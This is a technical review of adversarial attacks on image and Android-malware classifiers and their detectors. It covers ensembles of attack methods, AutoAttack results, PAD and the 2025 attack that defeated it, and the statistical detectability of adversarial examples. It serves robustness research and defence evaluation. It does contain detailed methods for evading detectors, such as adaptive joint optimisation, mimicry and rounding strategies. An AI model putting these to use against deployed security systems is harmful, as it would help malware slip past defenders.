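An attacker who runs several attack methods on the same input needs only one of them to work. If three methods each succeed on 30% of inputs, the attacker gets past the defence on 30% of inputs when the methods all succeed on the same ones, and on 90% when no two methods succeed on the same input. The gain can be especially large against a detector trained on only one method. In a 2017 experiment, a detector trained on FGSM missed 90% of JSMA examples.

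Attackers mix methods across a batch for a different purpose, since this changes the batch's statistics but not the chance of success on any one input.

### Keep any success, or build on an earlier result

The simplest approach is to run every method starting from the original input and keep any result that succeeds. AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, works this way. Adding a method can never lower the number of inputs on which the attacker succeeds, because the attacker discards failed results.

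An attacker can instead start one method from another's output. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested a detector with such a sequence, called AA+Refine. AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, first produces images that fool the classifier. A version of PGD then alters those images further over 80 steps, aiming to keep the wrong label and get past the detector. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes an earlier method, Composite Adversarial Attacks, that searches automatically for a good sequence.

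An attacker with a full copy of the defence can test every result privately and send only the ones that work. Without a copy, the attacker has to submit each attempt to the real system, where every failure risks setting off the detector.

### How much do the methods overlap?

The share of inputs on which at least one method succeeds depends on how the successes are related. For three methods that each succeed on 30% of inputs:

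| Relation between the successes | At least one method succeeds |
|---|---|
| All three succeed on the same inputs | 30% |
| The successes are independent | 66% |
| No two methods succeed on the same input | 90% |

In the independent case, all three methods fail on an input with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so at least one succeeds on about 66% of inputs. The average success rate is 30% in every row, so an evaluator who reports only the average doesn't show whether the defence has a minor problem or is nearly useless.

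When a defence combines a classifier and a detector, the evaluator has to count the attacks that evade both with the same input. Suppose FGSM fools the classifier but the detector flags the result, while JSMA escapes the detector but the classifier still labels the result correctly. Each layer has failed once, but the attacker has no input that evades both.

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack's four attacks separately and together on more than 50 classifiers. Their measurements show how much real methods overlap. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square searches at random instead of following gradients.

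The next table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 classifiers under attack, with an L-infinity budget of about 8/255. The last column shows the calculated accuracy that would remain if the four attacks succeeded independently.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data (2019) | 89.7% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% | 20% |
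| Bilateral adversarial training (2019) | 92.8% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 5% |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 4% |
| Modified softmax loss (2020) | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 0% | 0% |

The attacks succeed on the same images far more often than independent attacks would. On the first classifier, adding the other three attacks to the best one succeeded on only about one more image in 10,000. A likely reason is that some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, where any competent attack can change the label. In the main results for classifiers without random components, running all four attacks never beat the best one by more than 2.2 percentage points. For classifiers with random components, the largest gain was 3.8 points.

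But the attacker does not know in advance which attack will work best. On the k-winners-take-all classifier, FAB failed on every image that had been labelled correctly, while Square was the most effective of the four attacks. Averaging the four results gives an accuracy of 43%, more than twice the 18.5% that remains when the attacker can use whichever attack succeeds on each image. On the last classifier, PGD with the usual loss left an accuracy of 89.5%, although two other attacks reduced it to zero. Most of the gain from trying several methods therefore comes from avoiding a bad choice.

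One cause of such failures is the scale of the classifier's logits. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 8 and two other classes have 5 and 2. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of about 95%, and PGD can follow the gradient of the usual loss. If the defender multiplies every logit by 100, no label changes, but the probability comes so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the classifier appears robust.

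The newer loss avoids this by dividing the correct class's lead over the runner-up by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. This ratio is 3/6 before the multiplication and 300/600 after it, so the rescaling has no effect. PGD with this loss had the smallest worst-case shortfall of the four attacks, never finishing more than 12 points behind the best.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark. But AutoAttack tests only the classifier, so a good score does not show that a detector would catch the attacks that succeed.

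### Counting a detector's misses

In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) apply the same worst-case rule to per-input detectors. They alter each clean image with several attacks and discard the versions that fail to fool the classifier. They count the detector as successful on that image only if it flags every remaining version.

Trying several methods on each input can greatly reduce a detector's score, because the attacker needs only one of them to fool the classifier and evade the detector. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the successful examples from each of four methods, and all four methods fool the classifier on every image. If the detector misses the same images each time, it still scores 90%. If its misses are independent, it scores 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and if no two misses fall on the same image, it scores only 60%.

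The attackers in this evaluation do not know about the detector, so the lower scores come only from the use of several attack methods. Granese and colleagues report that, in this setting, detectors trained on adversarial examples did about as well as detectors trained only on clean images, so training on one attack helped little when the attacker could use others.

### Why a detector trained on one method misses another

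A detector trained on adversarial examples learns where a particular attack method tends to put them. Granese and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for points in a plane and two versions of PGD. One maximises the usual loss, which pushes points across the boundary into the other class's region. The other maximises the classifier's uncertainty, which moves points towards the area where the classifier gives both classes similar probabilities.

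| Detector's training examples | Accuracy on "usual loss" attack | Accuracy on "uncertainty" attack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 71% | 62% |
| Uncertainty | 63% | 87% |
| Both | 66% | 80% |

A detector trained on both attacks did better on each attack than a detector trained only on the other, but worse than one trained only on that attack.

Grosse and colleagues found a much more lopsided result with their outlier class. When they trained it only on FGSM examples from MNIST, 90.4% of JSMA examples received a wrong ordinary label, compared with 16.2% after training on both methods. When they trained it only on JSMA examples, it let through 20.8% of FGSM examples at a budget of 0.1, under 3% at 0.275 and 0.3% at 0.6.

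Grosse and colleagues suggest that FGSM examples seem to lie well away from the clean images, whereas JSMA examples may lie between the clean classes. A detector can separate FGSM examples with a boundary far from the clean data, but JSMA examples would then fall on the clean side of it. A boundary close enough to the clean images to catch JSMA examples would also catch most FGSM examples. However, it would flag more clean images too, as the outlier class did when it was trained on JSMA examples.

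The difference could also arise because JSMA targets a particular ordinary class and never the outlier class, while FGSM only moves the input away from its correct label, so the input may end up in the outlier class by accident. Grosse and colleagues could not tell whether protection carries over from stronger to weaker methods in general, or only from targeted to untargeted ones. They ran this comparison only on MNIST.

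### A 2026 verifier trained on PGD

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector is a second network, the verifier, which checks the classifier's answer. It starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, seven steps of PGD produce images that make the classifier output a chosen wrong label and make the verifier stop giving the correct one. The attack also pushes each image's internal activations towards those typical of the wrong class. The verifier then learns to give these images their original labels.

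The classifier labels an image, and the verifier computes its own probability for that label. The score is 1 minus this probability. If the classifier outputs "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 10%, the score is 0.9. The defender rejects the image if its score reaches a threshold. The threshold differs between classes and rejects about 5% of clean images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked this defence with full knowledge of both networks. For each attack, they collected 1,000 images to which the classifier assigned the chosen wrong label, then counted how many the verifier accepted. APGD adjusts its step size automatically, like the PGD versions in AutoAttack. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

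| Dataset | PGD (L-infinity) | APGD (L-infinity) | AA+Refine (L-infinity) | Carlini–Wagner (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 58% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 57% | 57% | 56% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 51% | 51% | 38% |

The attacks reached the chosen label at least 96% of the time, so these figures are close to joint success rates. The verifier still clearly improves on the four simpler detectors in the comparison. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each one directly, about 97% or more of the successful examples got through. Training against attacks accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the share that bypassed the verifier rose from 54% to nearly 100% in a separate CIFAR-10 test.

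The three L-infinity attacks had almost identical results, even though the verifier had trained only on PGD. Starting from AutoAttack's output gave the attacker no measurable advantage. This may be because AA+Refine, like the ordinary PGD attack, ends with 80 steps of PGD against the verifier, and the starting point matters little. Vashagh and Razavi-Far read the similar results as a sign that the verifier had learned something common to L-infinity attacks.

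However, attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who kept the best of the three results for each image would get past the verifier about 58% of the time if the attacks' successes overlapped completely, and about 92% if they were independent. Heavy overlap seems more likely because all three attacks are closely related to PGD, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far report only the separate rates.

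The Carlini–Wagner attack, which brought the jump to 96%, differed from the L-infinity attacks in its method, distance measure and budget. The L-infinity attacks could change each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 features by up to 8/255, so the largest possible L2 change was about 1.7. The Carlini–Wagner attack had an L2 budget of 3.0, so some of its advantage may come from the larger budget rather than from any gap in the verifier's training.

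Image size may also explain the exception on STL-10. SVHN images have the same dimensions as CIFAR-10 images, but STL-10 images are originally 96 by 96 pixels. At that size, changing every feature by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 5.2, so an L2 budget of 3.0 is the tighter limit. This explanation is inferred from the image sizes, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not give it themselves. A test with matched budgets would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

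### Training against a mixture of malware attacks

A defender might respond by training on several attack methods at once. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, tried this with neural networks that classify Android applications as malware or benign. They used no separate detector, so "detection" here means that the classifier still labels the altered malware as malware.

A "mixture of attacks" combines methods on a single program. In its basic form, the attacker runs several methods and keeps the result with the highest loss. With only two classes, that result evades the classifier whenever any of the results does. In the repeated form, the attacker runs all the methods again on the highest-loss result from the previous round, for up to five rounds.

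Li and Li tested six classifiers against 26 attacks: ten that use gradients, four that do not, five standard ways of disguising software, three mixtures and four transfer attacks. The next table shows detection rates for four of the classifiers on 800 malware examples from the DREBIN collection. One classifier had no special training, and the other three had each trained on a different attack. The last trained on a basic mixture of four versions of PGD, three that each follow a different distance measure and one that uses Adam, a common optimisation method.

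| Attack | No special training | Trained on an FGSM variant | Trained on PGD with Adam | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| PGD, L1 | 0% | 41.5% | 49.0% | 90.1% |
| PGD, L2 | 0.6% | 96.0% | 89.4% | 96.0% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 0% | 48.8% | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| PGD with Adam | 0.4% | 93.5% | 89.3% | 96.6% |
| Basic mixture of the four | 0% | 30.1% | 45.0% | 71.1% |
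| Repeated mixture | 0% | 22.8% | 15.0% | 65.1% |
| Repeated mixture plus GDKDE | 0% | 4.5% | 14.9% | 63.1% |

The classifier trained on the FGSM variant detected an average of 70% of examples across the four separate PGD attacks, but only 30% when the attacker could choose the best result for each program. Repeating the process reduced detection to 23%. Adding GDKDE, a method that also moves malware towards regions where benign programs are common, reduced it to 4.5%. The same classifier caught 67% of GDKDE examples when that method ran alone, so a fairly weak method can add a lot to a combination.

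Building on earlier results helped much more here than it did against the image verifier. One possible reason is that Li and Li let the attacker make as many changes as the software rules allow, so each round can add to the last, whereas AA+Refine has to stay within a fixed distance of the original image.

Training on the mixture greatly improved the classifier, which then detected at least 90% of examples from 19 of the 26 attacks. It still did poorly against L-infinity PGD, the three mixtures and the methods that imitate benign programs. Li and Li suggest that the L-infinity attack was too weak during training, when it ran for 100 steps, compared with up to 1,000 in testing.

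The protection was weaker on AndroZoo, a more recent collection of applications. With the same training, detection was 42% against the basic mixture, 30% against the repeated one and 19% with GDKDE added. Against L-infinity PGD alone, the classifier trained on the mixture detected 52%, even though the mixture included that attack, while the one trained on the FGSM variant detected 98%. Li and Li attribute the lower rate to spreading the training over four attacks instead of concentrating on one.

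An attacker can also gain by running one method many times. In the mimicry attack, the attacker alters malware to resemble a chosen benign program. When the attacker imitated one benign program, the classifier trained on the mixture detected 96% of examples on DREBIN and 58% on AndroZoo. Detection fell to 80% and 23% when the attacker tried 30 benign programs and kept the best result.

The extra training also increased false alarms. On DREBIN, the false-positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.7%.

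These results probably overstate how well the attacks would work in practice, because altered malware is useful only if it still runs. Li and Li checked ten altered programs, two of which could not run on their emulator even before alteration. Of the other eight, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three would not install.

Li and Li also trained a combination of several networks against the mixture. On DREBIN, the combination detected 38% of the examples from the repeated mixture, while a single network with the same training detected 65%. On AndroZoo, the combination detected 60% and the single network 30%. Their explanation for the difference is that combining networks helps only when the individual networks are already fairly robust to the attack.

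## Do more detectors stop an attacker who knows about all of them?

More detectors usually don't stop an attacker who knows about all of them, because the attacker can search for one input that passes them all. In most published tests, this search succeeds. Extra detectors often force the attacker to make larger changes, but the increase may be small. In 2017, adding three detectors to an image classifier raised the average change an attacker needed by about 60%, and the altered images still looked normal. A malware defence from 2023 did much better because its detector flags the large changes an attacker needs to fool its classifier, but outsiders got past it two years later.

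### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose each of two detectors misses 10% of adversarial examples. Together they miss 1% (10% of 10%) only if the misses are independent, meaning that an example that gets past the first detector is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If both detectors miss the same examples, together they still miss 10%.

The 10% also applies to a particular set of adversarial examples, often ones made without taking the detectors into account. An attacker who knows the detectors can search outside that set for an input that the classifier mislabels and both detectors accept. Such inputs may be very rare, but the attacker needs only one for each original image and can use gradients to search for it.

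Adding a detector never makes evasion easier if the defender keeps the other thresholds fixed, but it adds false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 5% of clean inputs together flag up to 10%, or 9.75% if their false alarms are independent. To guarantee a total of at most 5%, the defender can limit each detector to 2.5%.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, with a shift of 0.3 standard deviations and a batch of 50, a single test at a 5% false-positive rate has a power of 68%. Running two tests at 2.5% each keeps the combined false-positive rate at or below 5%, but lowers each test's power to 56%. Together they would catch 81% of attacks if their misses were independent, but only 56% if the attacker made their misses coincide, which is fewer than the single test catches.

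### Three combined defences from 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining weak defences produces a strong one. They adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to three combined defences and ran it on samples of 100 test images, excluding any the classifier already mislabelled.

The first defence, feature squeezing, makes two simplified versions of an image. One reduces the number of colours, which removes small changes to many pixels. The other replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The classifier computes probabilities for the original and both simplified versions, and the system flags the image if any two sets differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy against FGSM and JSMA on MNIST, on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images.

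He et al. optimised each image against two copies of the classifier, one of which received a smoothed version of the image. Colour reduction leaves no usable gradient, so they ignored it during the search and kept only results that passed the complete detector. The attack succeeded on every image. The next table gives the average L2 distance it needed.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
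| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour reduction alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector that combines both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the attacker had to make changes 23% larger to evade the combined detector than to evade colour reduction alone. Warren He and colleagues call these changes very small, but they put the altered images at a distance of 4.76 from the originals. According to Carlini and Wagner, people begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at a distance of about 3.8.

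On CIFAR-10, the combined detector appeared easier to evade than colour reduction alone, probably because the search against colour reduction alone missed smaller changes that would have worked. An image that passes the combined detector will usually also fool the classifier after colour reduction, so a better attack on colour reduction alone should have found changes of about 0.6 or less.

The second defence uses 21 classifiers for MNIST: a generalist that classifies all ten digits and 20 specialists that each classify only some of them. The system gives an answer full confidence when the generalist and every specialist that covers that digit agree. Its designers expected that no input would fool all the classifiers at once.

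He and colleagues minimised the summed losses of all the classifiers that could output the target digit. This made those classifiers agree on a wrong answer for every image, at an average distance of 2.50. That is 81% more than the 1.38 for a single classifier, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit of using several, because this attack had to produce a randomly chosen digit, while the 1.38 appears to come from an attack that accepted any error.

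For the third defence, they combined three CIFAR-10 detectors that separate teams had designed. The image detector is a network trained to tell clean photographs from adversarial ones. The activation detector does the same using the classifier's internal activations. The density detector measures how typical an image's features are in the classifier's last hidden layer. The system flags an image if any of the three does, so the attacker needs the highest of their scores to be below the threshold:

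D(x) = max(D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x))

This turns three detectors into one. He and colleagues attacked it with the extra-class construction that Carlini and Wagner had used on single detectors. The average distance was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the undefended classifier. He and colleagues conclude that the combination is hardly stronger than its strongest member, although their figures compare it only with the undefended classifier.

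They also attacked each detector separately and checked how often the results got past the other two:

| Detector under attack | Passes image detector | Passes activation detector | Passes density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Activation detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density detector adds almost nothing to the image or activation detector, because an attacker who evades either of those will nearly always evade it too, even without knowing it exists. The image and activation detectors work better together, since each catches about half of the examples that evade the other. A second detector can therefore stop many attacks from someone who knows about only the first. However, attacking all three together removed most of this advantage.

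### Six statistical tests at once

Batch detectors have a similar weakness. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked six two-sample tests together. The attacker starts with two sets of data from different distributions, such as photographs of cats and of dogs, and alters one set until the tests no longer detect the difference. The experiments do not attack a classifier.

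Two of the tests use MMD with different kernels, two train a classifier to tell the sets apart, and two compare smoothed averages at selected points or frequencies. Each test has a criterion that predicts its power. For the MMD tests, this is the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation. The attack takes 50 PGD steps to minimise a weighted sum of all six criteria:

w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₆F₆

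The combined test raises an alarm if any of its six tests does, with each test at a false-positive rate of 5%. Its power was 100% on all five datasets before the attack, and the next table shows its power afterwards. Blob and HDGM are synthetic datasets, and Higgs comes from particle physics. The last column is calculated from the power of the six separate tests under attack.

| Data | Inputs per set | Strongest single test | All six combined | Combined, if misses were independent |
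|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 100 | 72% | 85% | 83% |
| HDGM | 3,000 | 50% | 73% | 72% |
| Higgs | 5,000 | 26% | 42% | 42% |
| MNIST | 500 | 10% | 21% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 28% | 43% | 58% |

On four of the five datasets, multiplying the tests' individual miss rates under attack predicts the combined miss rate well. The attack therefore succeeded mainly by weakening every test, and the tests' tendency to miss the same inputs made much difference only on CIFAR-10. A defender who multiplied the miss rates measured before the attack would still have been badly wrong, because the attack raised those rates.

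On MNIST, the combined test may have had no useful power left against the attack. It flagged only 21% of the attacked pairs, while six independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm on about 26% of pairs that come from the same distribution.

The attack was much weaker when the attacker lacked the defender's kernel parameters and training data and had to train copies of the tests. In that setting, the combined test kept a power of 75% on MNIST. Xu and colleagues also had to choose the attack's weights by hand for each dataset, which limits its practical use. They suspect that poor weights made the attack less effective on synthetic data with more than 15 dimensions.

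These figures do not transfer directly to a layered defence, where the attacker must also use part of the perturbation budget to fool a classifier. That makes the task harder, but the attacker can start from ordinary clean images, which makes it easier because there is no existing difference between cats and dogs to hide.

Xu and colleagues had more success with a single test that they trained against attacks. Each training round alters one set to lower the test's criterion, then adjusts the kernel to raise it again. Against a new attack that also targeted this test, its power was 98% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10. Adding the six older tests left the MNIST figure unchanged and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 95%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the training.

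The trained test did poorly on the other datasets. Its power under attack was 19% on Blob, 23% on Higgs and zero on HDGM. On Higgs and HDGM, it had also lost much of its power against unaltered data. Xu and colleagues suggest that it needed more training data.

### A malware detector trained together with its classifier

The most developed case for adding a detector comes from Android malware. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) combines a malware classifier with an adversary detector and trains both against attacks on the pair. If the detector accepts a program, the classifier's label stands. If the detector flags a program that the classifier labels benign, the system returns "not sure" and leaves it for further analysis. The attacker therefore has to get a "benign" label without being flagged.

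Training of this kind works best when the defender can find the strongest attack at each step. An ordinary search may stop at a minor peak and miss a higher one elsewhere. PAD reduces this risk by using a convex detector, whose score curves upwards along every straight line through the space of inputs. During training, the defender looks for the altered program x′ that maximises

F(x′) − λ · g(x′)

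where F is the classifier's loss, g is the detector's score and λ is a weight. Suppose F curves upwards by at most 2 in any direction, g curves upwards by at least 1, and λ is 3. The whole expression then curves downwards by at least 1 everywhere, so it has a single peak that a gradient search can climb.

Li and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the search approaches the best attack. After T steps on inputs with d features, the share of the original gap that remains is at most

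exp(−r · T / d)

where r depends on the curvatures and is at most 1. With the 10,000 features in their experiments and a search of 100 steps, this bound is at least 0.99. It therefore guarantees at most a 1% reduction in the gap, although the search may do far better in practice. A second theorem shows that training settles down over time. Neither theorem rules out a successful attack on any particular program.

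The conditions may also fail for a real network. Li and colleagues measured the curvature on 100 programs from each of two datasets. PAD usually curved downwards much more strongly than an ordinary classifier, but on one dataset, Malscan, it still curved upwards in some directions.

PAD was tested against 18 adaptive attacks. The next table shows the share of altered malware that each of four defences stopped under two of the strongest attacks. One is the repeated mixture, which here combines three versions of PGD, and the other is the mimicry attack with 30 benign programs.

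| Defence | Repeated mixture, DREBIN | Repeated mixture, Malscan | Mimicry, DREBIN | Mimicry, Malscan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0% | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| Ordinary classifier with convex detector | 0% | 1% | 10% | 7% |
| Classifier trained on a mixture, no detector | 70% | 47% | 71% | 52% |
| PAD | 89% | 83% | 74% | 54% |

The convex detector was almost useless with an ordinary classifier, but PAD, which pairs it with a classifier trained against attacks, stopped many more attacks than such a classifier alone. The difference seems to depend on how much the attacker has to change. The detector first learns to recognise programs in which random noise has altered many features, so it responds to large changes. An attacker can fool an ordinary classifier with only a few changes, which the detector misses. Training the classifier against attacks forces the attacker to make larger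 changes, which the detector is good at finding.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker needs at least three changes to fool the classifier, and the detector flags any input with more than 20. The attacker can then evade both with 3 to 20 changes. If training raises the minimum to 30, no number of changes evades both.

The mimicry attack avoids this conflict because malware that resembles benign programs can evade both the classifier and the detector. PAD stopped a share of mimicry attacks only one to four percentage points higher than the trained classifier alone did. Extra training on mimicry examples raised the share PAD stopped on DREBIN from 74% to 84%, but reduced its accuracy on unaltered programs.

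PAD also causes more false alarms. The rate at which its classifier labelled benign programs as malware rose from 0.5% to 2.4% on DREBIN and from 2.7% to 8.6% on Malscan. Most of this increase comes from training against attacks, since a classifier trained this way without a detector had slightly higher rates than PAD.

### The outside attack on PAD

In the original evaluation, five of the 18 adaptive attacks used the orthogonal method of Bryniarski and colleagues. On both datasets, PAD stopped exactly as much malware under these five attacks as it did with no attack. Simpler attacks got more malware past PAD, so the orthogonal ones had probably failed to optimise properly.

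*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) presents a stronger attack for yes-or-no features. Like earlier attacks, it searches with fractional values, because gradients need them, and then converts them to yes or no. Rounding every value at 0.5 can undo a successful attack that relied on many small fractions. The new attack instead ranks the features by how much the search changed them, then switches them one at a time until the program evades the defence. Its objective also keeps the number of changed features low and automatically adjusts the weight between the two layers.

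On Malscan, the attack got past PAD in 36% of cases with fewer than ten changed features, 90% with up to 50, and 95% with no limit. In the original evaluation, PAD stopped every attack at least 83% of the time, except mimicry with ten or more benign programs. Much of the difference came from how carefully the attackers searched. When Li and colleagues ran the L2 version of PGD with 200 steps, it succeeded about 4% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran the same kind of attack with up to 10,000 steps and their new rounding method, and it succeeded 80% of the time.

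PAD still did better than the other defences in the comparison. Four defences that added a detector to a classifier without training the classifier against attacks failed more than 90% of the time when the attacker made fewer than ten changes. One was an outlier class like the one Grosse and colleagues proposed. But when the attacker could make unlimited changes, the trained classifier failed 97% of the time without a detector and PAD failed 95% of the time, so the detector's benefit shrank to about two percentage points.

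These success rates were measured on lists of features, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not rebuild the altered programs. Li and colleagues had done so for their own attacks. In samples of 100 programs, 76 to 80 worked before the alteration, and 58 to 68 still worked the same way after it. So some of the successful attacks on PAD would probably produce programs that do not run.

### Shared features and conflicting demands

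An extra layer of defence adds little if it relies on the same information as the existing ones. *TriScore* (2026) combines three signs that an image differs from the training data: an energy score, probes near the boundary between classes, and the consistency of the classifier's output when the image is transformed. An attack aimed only at the classifier left 16% to 77% of images both mislabelled and undetected, depending on the network. When the attack also targeted the detector, the range rose to 86% to 99%.

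The same images also got past five standard detectors at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted any of them. Most of these detectors compute their scores from the classifier's outputs, so one set of normal-looking outputs can get past all of those. Combining the five with *TriScore* would add several sources of false alarms but hardly any protection from this attack.

Layers are more useful when a change that evades one makes another harder to evade. Colour reduction and smoothing had this effect on MNIST, where evading the combined detector took larger changes than evading either method alone. USAD's two statistics seem to have the same effect, since an attacker can restore a normal spread fairly easily but struggles to keep a wrong label stable under noise. In Zhou and colleagues' own test, the combination was much harder to evade than either part.

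Evading detectors that measure different things does not always require conflicting changes to an input. Kaya and colleagues' attack evaded tests on every layer of a network at once. Researchers can only tell whether two detectors require conflicting changes by attacking them together.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far point out that detection can be as difficult as robust classification when the attacker knows everything about the defence. The PAD results are consistent with this, because the detector became useful only after the classifier was hard to fool.

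It is uncertain how well the newest defences would withstand attackers other than their designers. The results against adaptive attacks for USAD, *TriScore* and Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier come from the designers themselves, as PAD's first results did. Outside attackers may find changes that satisfy layers whose requirements seemed to conflict. Mimicry already does this to some extent against PAD.

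## Must adversarial examples always be statistically detectable?

Adversarial examples are not always statistically detectable in practice. A batch that fools a classifier more often than clean inputs do must differ from clean data. But a test may not use the features that show the difference, and an attacker may be able to make the difference too small to detect in a batch of realistic size. Reliable detectors for single inputs are also hard to build, because a detector that stops every attack within some distance could be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within half that distance. In 2021, one researcher checked published claims about detectors and found that most implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

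### The argument that they must differ

Grosse and colleagues based their test on the argument that adversarial examples cannot follow the distribution that the classifier has learned, because it would then label them correctly. They conclude that a consistent test will find the difference, given enough inputs. (A test is consistent if its power approaches 100% as the samples grow, whenever the two distributions differ.)

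The argument concerns the learned distribution, but the test compares the batch with training images, which come from the real distribution. For handwritten 3s, the real distribution covers all genuine 3s. Grosse and colleagues accept that adversarial examples are compatible with it, since an altered 3 is still a 3. This may mean only that each altered 3 could occur among genuine 3s, however rarely. Altered 3s could then still be distributed differently from genuine 3s, but the argument does not prove that they are.

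Another weakness of the argument is that classifiers also make mistakes on clean data. The decision tree in the same experiments labelled only 67.4% of clean MNIST images correctly. The images it got wrong were unaltered and came from the same source as the rest, so a wrong label does not prove that an input comes from a new distribution.

Comparing error rates fixes the argument. Suppose each input has one correct label, and the classifier mislabels 1% of clean inputs but 97% of adversarial ones. The distributions of clean and adversarial inputs must then differ, because mislabelled inputs are far more common among the adversarial ones. However, the defender cannot measure the difference in error rates without knowing the correct labels, and a program that could supply them would be a better classifier than the one under attack.

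### Differences that a test cannot see

The repaired argument applies to images but can fail for the features a classifier computes from them. In the earlier example, where cats and dogs swap features, the classifier mislabels every image but the distribution of features is unchanged. A test that uses only the features could not detect the swap even with unlimited data, although the photographs still show which animals are cats and which are dogs.

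Real attacks come close to being statistically undetectable. The logit mimicry attack by Hosseini and colleagues removed most of the difference between adversarial and normal inputs in a classifier's logits, and an attack by Kaya and colleagues reduced the difference at every layer of a network. The second attack also evaded a detector for inputs unlike the training data, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024).

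A test on raw pixels avoids this problem in principle, since a Gaussian kernel responds to any difference between two distributions, but the response can be tiny. In a made-up example, clean inputs are numbers whose third decimal is always even, and the attacker adds 0.001 to each. Checking the third decimal separates the two sets perfectly. Yet a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1 gives 0.412 and 0.413 a similarity of 0.999999, so the squared MMD between the sets is at most 2 × (1 − 0.999999) = 0.000002, which is too small to detect in any realistic batch.

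### Why consistency gives no batch size

Consistency guarantees that for each fixed attack some batch size is large enough, but not that one size is large enough for every attack. An attacker who knows the batch size can respond to a larger batch by making a smaller change to the distribution.

In the earlier one-dimensional test, if the attacker always keeps the shift at 1/√m standard deviations, where m is the batch size, the test's power is 26% whether the batch size is ten or a million. Real attackers have less freedom because they also have to change the labels, but there is no known result on how small the difference can become before the attack stops working.

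Grosse and colleagues proposed that a bounded number of examples would always reveal a difference, which a test's consistency does not guarantee. They treated this as a hypothesis and acknowledged that they could test it only on existing attack methods. Fifty examples were often enough for those methods, but this does not establish a bound for adversarial examples in general.

More data does help against a fixed difference that the test can detect. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the power of an MMD test on a classifier's features rose from 59% with 20 adversarial examples to 78% with 50 and 91% with 100. More data can also help when the attacker optimises against the test. Xu and colleagues attacked six two-sample tests at once and found that the tests' combined power on MNIST rose as the sets grew from 100 to 500 images, although it stayed far below its level without an attack. Similarly,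 SAMMD detected most batches from Kaya's attack once it had 2,000 examples for tuning and testing.

But a larger batch also makes the test more sensitive to harmless differences. If ordinary traffic has drifted from the reference set by 0.05 standard deviations, the one-dimensional test raises an alarm on 11% of clean batches of 69 and 80% of those of 2,500. With unlimited data, a consistent test would flag almost any real system, because no reference set matches the incoming traffic perfectly.

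### How far can a limited change move the statistic?

Xu and colleagues derive a bound on how much an attacker can change the estimated MMD² between two sets of m inputs by altering one of the sets. With probability at least 1 − p, they write,

|change in MMD²| ≤ (8L₂ε√d / √m) · √(2 log(2/p) + 2κ log(4R√m)) + 8L₁/√m

Here ε is the L-infinity budget and d is the number of features. L₂ limits how fast the kernel's value can change as an input moves, and L₁ does the same for changes in the kernel's parameters. The kernel has κ parameters, and R limits their size. The attacker can move the statistic further with a larger budget, more features or a steeper kernel. Xu and colleagues use the bound to argue that a small budget keeps the altered set close to the original, so the attack stays hard to notice.

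According to the formula, the attacker's influence also vanishes as m grows, which cannot be right for a fixed budget. Suppose two sets of numbers follow the same bell curve, except that one set is 0.1 higher. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower every number in that set by 0.1 and remove the difference, however many numbers the sets hold. The proof shows that the change in MMD² stays close to its average, but then treats that average as zero, which is accurate only as the budget approaches zero.

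An earlier line of the same proof gives a bound that holds for any budget:

|change in MMD²| ≤ 4L₂ε√d

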